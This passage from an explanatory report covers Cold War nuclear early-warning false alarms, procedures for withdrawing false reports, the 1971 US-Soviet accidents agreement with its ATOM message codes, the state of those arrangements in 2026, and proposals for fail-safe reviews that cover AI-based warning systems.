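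According to Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 provides for two fixed ground sites that process satellite data at the same time, with one designated as the main site. This allows a quick changeover, but if both sites run the same software, the same fault or intruder may affect both. Two copies of a learned system would have this problem too. A backup that used simple hand-written rules would provide a more independent check, though it might miss faint launches.

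### Taking back a false report

The most detailed public rules for withdrawing a report apply to units that warn troops in a war zone, not to warnings of an attack on North America. They are still a useful example of how to limit the damage from an unexplained error.

Two-action release requires an operator to act twice to send a report. It protects against an accidental press but not against a misreading, because an operator who believes the report will press the button again. When a site commander drops the second action in a crisis, the unit depends more on being able to withdraw a report after sending it.

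A unit that has sent a false report must cancel it twice, once as a data message and once by voice on a conference call. The caller then polls the main users one by one. If a user doesn't answer, the caller announces "Nothing Heard", moves on and normally tries that user on another line. Users may leave the call if they have more urgent work, and they probably would if they believed missiles were coming, so the people who most need to hear the cancellation could miss it.

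If the false reports continue, the unit may disable its own outgoing links. It must also report any change in its capability that lasts, or seems likely to last, more than two minutes, and estimate when normal service will return. The Missile Warning Center then tells the commanders affected. By Blair's account, NORAD would have counted an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, so a crew that shut down a link without telling anyone could make the shutdown look like sabotage.

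### Precautions that the other side can see

Some steps protect the forces in case the warning is real, as when Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, because many further decisions stand between starting an engine and attacking the Soviet Union.

Podvig accepts that the step was arguably reversible, but he hoped someone would have thought twice before sounding the alarm on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was unreliable.

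The precautions may have gone beyond starting engines and launching a command aircraft. According to the National Security Archive, the *New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that the military had informed submarine crews. The Pentagon's fact sheet did not mention either. Afterwards the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. This rule is sensible because a commander can call off a precaution while the cause is still in doubt.

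Precautions are easy to reverse only if the other side doesn't react to them. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own systems and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If each country treats the other's precautions as evidence of an attack, a fault in one country's computer can lead to what looks like confirmation. The first country sees false signs of missiles and prepares its bombers. The second sees the bombers and raises its own alert, and the first then has real intelligence that seems to support the false warning.

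#### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet Union reacted to the alarm of November 1979 only after it was over. On 13 November, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance passed to Carter that day. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the President or the Secretary of Defense, which meant the world could come to the brink of war without its leaders knowing. He said such errors had to be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

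No warning system can meet that standard. But his complaint about the President was reasonable, since Carter could not have reassured Moscow about an alert he didn't know about.

American officials disagreed about how to answer. In a telegram briefing NATO allies, the State Department warned that Moscow might use the incident to turn them against the new missiles planned for Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it foolish to look for hidden motives. He wrote that false alerts were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Americans would worry too if they learned of a similar Soviet alert.

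Shulman lost the argument. On 4 December a fairly junior State Department official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman thought this wording gratuitously insulting, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet government answered on 19 December that it had not wanted a polemic and that its concern was "profound and natural".

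The Soviet leadership wanted to stop the new missiles, but it also had a real interest in knowing whether American computers might start a war. The American reply addressed only the first concern. It could also have explained what an American alert involved, which would have helped Moscow when another occurred seven months later.

This time the Soviet Union reacted publicly. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the Soviet news agency TASS as saying that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes. That was an exaggeration, but the U.S. government was releasing little information to correct it. Brown had told Carter in his U.S. Department of Defense memorandum that they would be "brutally honest internally" but pursue the repairs with as little publicity as possible, partly because he feared that such incidents would weaken Soviet belief in the American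 deterrent.

### Asking Moscow

In the accidents agreement of 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also covered unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, and neither country had to establish the cause before giving notice.

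A protocol signed in 1976 was meant to make these messages faster. It took effect in March 1977 and seems to have stayed secret until 2013. Drennon (1977), in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon paper for the White House, includes its text. Each side held the full wording of six messages in advance, so the sender needed to transmit only a code word and a number:

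| Code | What it reports | Does it ask for clarification? |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear explosion | No |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on the sender's warning systems | Yes |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with the sender's warning systems or their communications | Yes |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, which may be heading abroad | No |
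| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the other side's actions | Yes |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side might misread the sender's actions | No |

A government that received one of the three requests had to urgently send whatever relevant information it had. For the other three, it could decide whether a reply was necessary.

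The codes mattered because the hotline was slow. By Drennon's figures, the Pentagon could send a message of two or three sentences within five minutes, and translating an official message from Moscow took about ten. If the Soviet side worked at the same speed, a question and an answer in ordinary prose would have taken half an hour, as long as a land-based missile's flight. A code removed the need to translate the question, but somebody still had to write and translate the answer. (These figures are from 1977, and the equipment has changed since.)

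The bigger obstacle was getting permission, because the duty officer had to confirm that the President had approved a message before sending it. In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, nobody told the President while the screens still showed missiles. The declassified chronologies of June 1980 mention no message to Moscow, and it seems unlikely that anyone could have sent one in time. None of the six codes really fitted either. ATOM 222 comes closest, but the Americans had not detected any objects, because a computer was producing false detections.

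An answer from Moscow would also have been hard to use. A government would deny launching missiles whether or not it had, so a bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Information that the crew can check is much more useful. If Moscow replies that it launched one research rocket from a named site four minutes ago, the crew can compare this with the satellite data and the radar track. The same applies to ATOM 333. A state that is faking the data will deny it, but if its own warning systems are suffering similar interference, the sun becomes a more likely cause.

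#### What remains in 2026

Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. The 1971 agreement did not depend on that treaty. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement has no end date, and the 1976 protocol lasts as long as the agreement does. Formally, then, Washington and Moscow can still send each other all six messages, but whether they ever have is unknown. Drennon noted that former presidents had kept nearly all their use of the hotline private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that the messages have never been sent.

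The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* that neither the hotline nor the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages day and night, arose from a formal treaty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the centers' staff contacted each other every two hours to test the line and could send messages unrelated to any treaty. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level military talks, according to AFP's *US, Russia agree to reestablish high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026).

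The treaty's expiry did remove one protection, a ban on either side interfering with the other's early-warning systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts might now take a blinded satellite for the start of an attack. The pipeline fires of 1975 showed that this risk already existed. The 1971 agreement still requires each side to report signs of interference, but that is much weaker than a promise not to interfere.

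Advance notice of missile tests is the most practical of these arrangements because it removes one innocent explanation before a warning appears. Korotchenko, a Russian commentator, told TASS that the two countries had exchanged such notices under New START and ought to continue. A separate 1988 agreement, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published, requires them to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches through the risk reduction centers.

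Other countries' launches are a growing part of the problem. According to a figure Hayes cites, the American base that runs the infrared satellites detects between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, whereas recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) argues that more tests and space launches, by more countries and companies, increase the danger that somebody will mistake one for a first strike. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states issued a non-binding appeal for all countries to give at least a day's notice of launches, including the site, class of rocket and direction of flight, according to Российская газета's *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026). A country planning an attack could falsely announce a test, so crews still have to check that each launch matches its notice.

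### Were the human safeguards good, or only lucky?

In a June 1980 memorandum that Time later quoted, Brown told Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machines' errors. They also wanted the officers who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it, because each job requires its own judgement under extreme pressure.

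Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was much less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officials might then have launched the bombers, or worse. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator let the military avoid harder questions about how it had designed the system. Blair objected to the war plans. He argued that once they included launching missiles while an attack was still on its way, the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation became weaker.

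Brown's claim of "no chance" went further than the record could support. The crews had faced six notable false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without doing anything irreversible. By the usual statistical standard, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The true rate was surely far lower, because so many people would have had to make mistakes in turn, but the evidence for that is the system's design, not its record.

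Sagan's coincidence was unlikely on any given night. In early 1980, duty officers held 69 conferences on possible threats in six months. At that rate, the chance that an unrelated conference would begin during a 33-minute false alarm was slightly under 1%. This estimate treats the two events as independent, but in a crisis both sides would be moving forces, and crews would be more ready to believe what they saw. Podvig (2025) also concludes in *False alarms and incidents* that a crisis could make such alarms significantly more dangerous.

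The argument that calm politics prevented disaster fits November 1979 better than June 1980. By June the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were poor, yet the crews still rejected the data within minutes. They had good evidence, since the sensors had detected no attack and the numbers made no sense. None of these alarms involved a realistic false attack during a confrontation, which would have been much harder to judge.

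Podvig's criticism of the human safeguard is the most useful for writing procedures. On 3 June people had direct sensor data showing no attack, but following the checklist still led to a Threat Assessment Conference. If the checklist's writers assume that an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape the operators' judgement too. Keeping a human in the process helps only if that person has the authority, and a written option, to stop it.

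### Reviews and shared procedures

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of whether a state's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind older reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need people from both groups.

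Those conducting such a review could ask whether a crew that stopped trusting a learned warning system could switch it off and still assess an attack in time. They could also ask whether the backup shares training data with that system, and who may decide to switch the system off at three in the morning. They would also have to return whenever a contractor changed the model, because a review every few years could approve software that the military no longer used.

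Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with their adversaries. He points out that SI 534-16 is full of terms that outsiders don't know, so the countries have little common language for discussing a warning as it happens. He calls sharing a minimum step towards meeting a duty under the laws of armed conflict to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. That legal claim is debatable, and he doesn't argue it in detail.

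Knowing these procedures would also help a deceiver. Someone who knew exactly what makes a crew release a report, or when the second action is no longer required, would know what to imitate and when. Hayes partly answers this objection by noting that public information, much of it from Strategic Command, already reveals many of the details that the censors removed. But explaining what an alert commits a country to is different from explaining how a sensor classifies something as a missile. Moscow did not need to know how NORAD's radars worked to understand that ten fighters taking off in November 1979 were not the start of an attack.
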